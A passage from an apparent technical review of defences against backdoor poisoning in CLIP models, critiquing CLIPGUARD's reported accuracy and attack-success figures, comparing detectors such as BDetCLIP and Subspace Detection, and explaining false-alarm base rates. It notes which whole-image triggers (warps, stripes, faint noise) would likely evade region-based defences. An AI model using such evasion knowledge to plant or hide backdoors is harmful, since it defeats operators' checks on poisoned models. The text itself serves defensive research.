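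The loss in clean accuracy is less certain. Based on one table in the paper, clean accuracy for the same three attacks fell from 58.95% to an average of 57.76%. That table lists 58.37% for the physical trigger after cleaning, but another lists 52.37% with an identical ASR. If the lower number is right, the average after cleaning is 55.76%, and the loss is about 3 points instead of 1. On STL-10, with four conventional attacks, clean accuracy fell by 6 points, from 90.04% to 83.95%.

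Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe the ImageNet subset as ten classes that are easy to classify, so an accuracy of 57.76% is surprisingly low. The poisoned models of Sun and colleagues scored about the same on all 1,000 classes. If the test did use ten classes and the errors were spread evenly, 4.7% of images would fall in any given wrong class. Ordinary mistakes would then explain the remaining ASR of 4.87%.

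The backdoors were also stronger than most, with 10% of the fine-tuning images poisoned, compared with 0.3% in the tests of InverTune. Reducing this to 5% changed little, but an attacker could expect to poison far less than 5% of a web dataset.

### Triggers that have no region

CLIPGUARD relies on the trigger being in one place. If a trigger covers the whole image, masking one of 64 cells leaves more than 98% of it intact, so losing that part of the trigger should barely change the embedding. The most sensitive cells will probably be those containing the main object, so CLIPGUARD would paint over that object and leave the trigger.

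It should therefore miss the faint noise of BadCLIP (Bai), the stripes of SIG and the warp of WaNet. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested none of these. They did test Blended, and contrary to this expectation, the ASR fell from 99.40% to 5.92%. Perhaps the overlay covered only part of the image, or CLIPGUARD repainted so much that little of the trigger was left. A test on WaNet would be more informative, because a warp can't be confined to a sticker or a translucent shape.

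Small subjects cause the opposite error. If a clean photograph shows a distant bird against the sky, removing the bird moves the embedding a long way and lowers the match with "bird", just as removing a trigger would. The score can't distinguish the bird from a trigger, which may account for much of the lost clean accuracy. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy present CLIPGUARD as requiring no clean validation data, but they also say that the threshold for sensitive cells depends on the dataset, so an operator would need some typical images to choose it.

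### Which check fits which defender

| Method | What the defender needs | Output | What it can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local density detector | The training images and a CLIP trained on them | A ranking by isolation | Poison from rare or repeated images |
| BDetCLIP | Image and text embeddings, a class list, some clean images | A score for each image | A weak reaction to the texts from a trigger's effect |
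| Subspace Detection | Image and text embeddings, caption variants, some clean images | A distance for each image | A trigger from an unusual style |
| CLIPGUARD | Image and text embeddings, suitable thresholds | A repainted image | A trigger from a small subject |

For a fast service with a fixed list of classes, BDetCLIP needs the least computation. There is better evidence for Subspace Detection on warps and for CLIPGUARD on visible patches. An operator could run BDetCLIP on every image and send only borderline ones to a slower method, but both methods may make the same errors, and no one seems to have published tests of such a combination.

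When triggered images are rare, a flag on any one image is unreliable. Suppose one upload in 10,000 has a trigger, and a detector catches 95% of these but also flags 1% of clean images. Fewer than 1% of the flagged images would then contain a trigger. At least 30% of the images in Niu and colleagues' test sets had triggers. This higher proportion doesn't affect AUROC, but it would make the same detector's flags correct far more often.

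Flagging an image doesn't identify the trigger. CLIPGUARD comes closest because it marks a region of the image, but that region may include some background or cover only part of the trigger. The model's predicted class for a flagged image is more useful, since for a triggered image it is usually the target class. A defender who later gets access to the weights could run trigger inversion for that class without first searching for the target.

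An input filter also can't establish whether the model is poisoned. A filter with a 1% false alarm rate flags about ten of every 1,000 uploads even when the model is clean. If the model assigns the flagged images to many different classes, they are probably false alarms. If it labels nearly all of them "mushroom" when they show cars and kitchens, the operator has good reason to have the model scanned. The model may still be poisoned even if the filter flags nothing.
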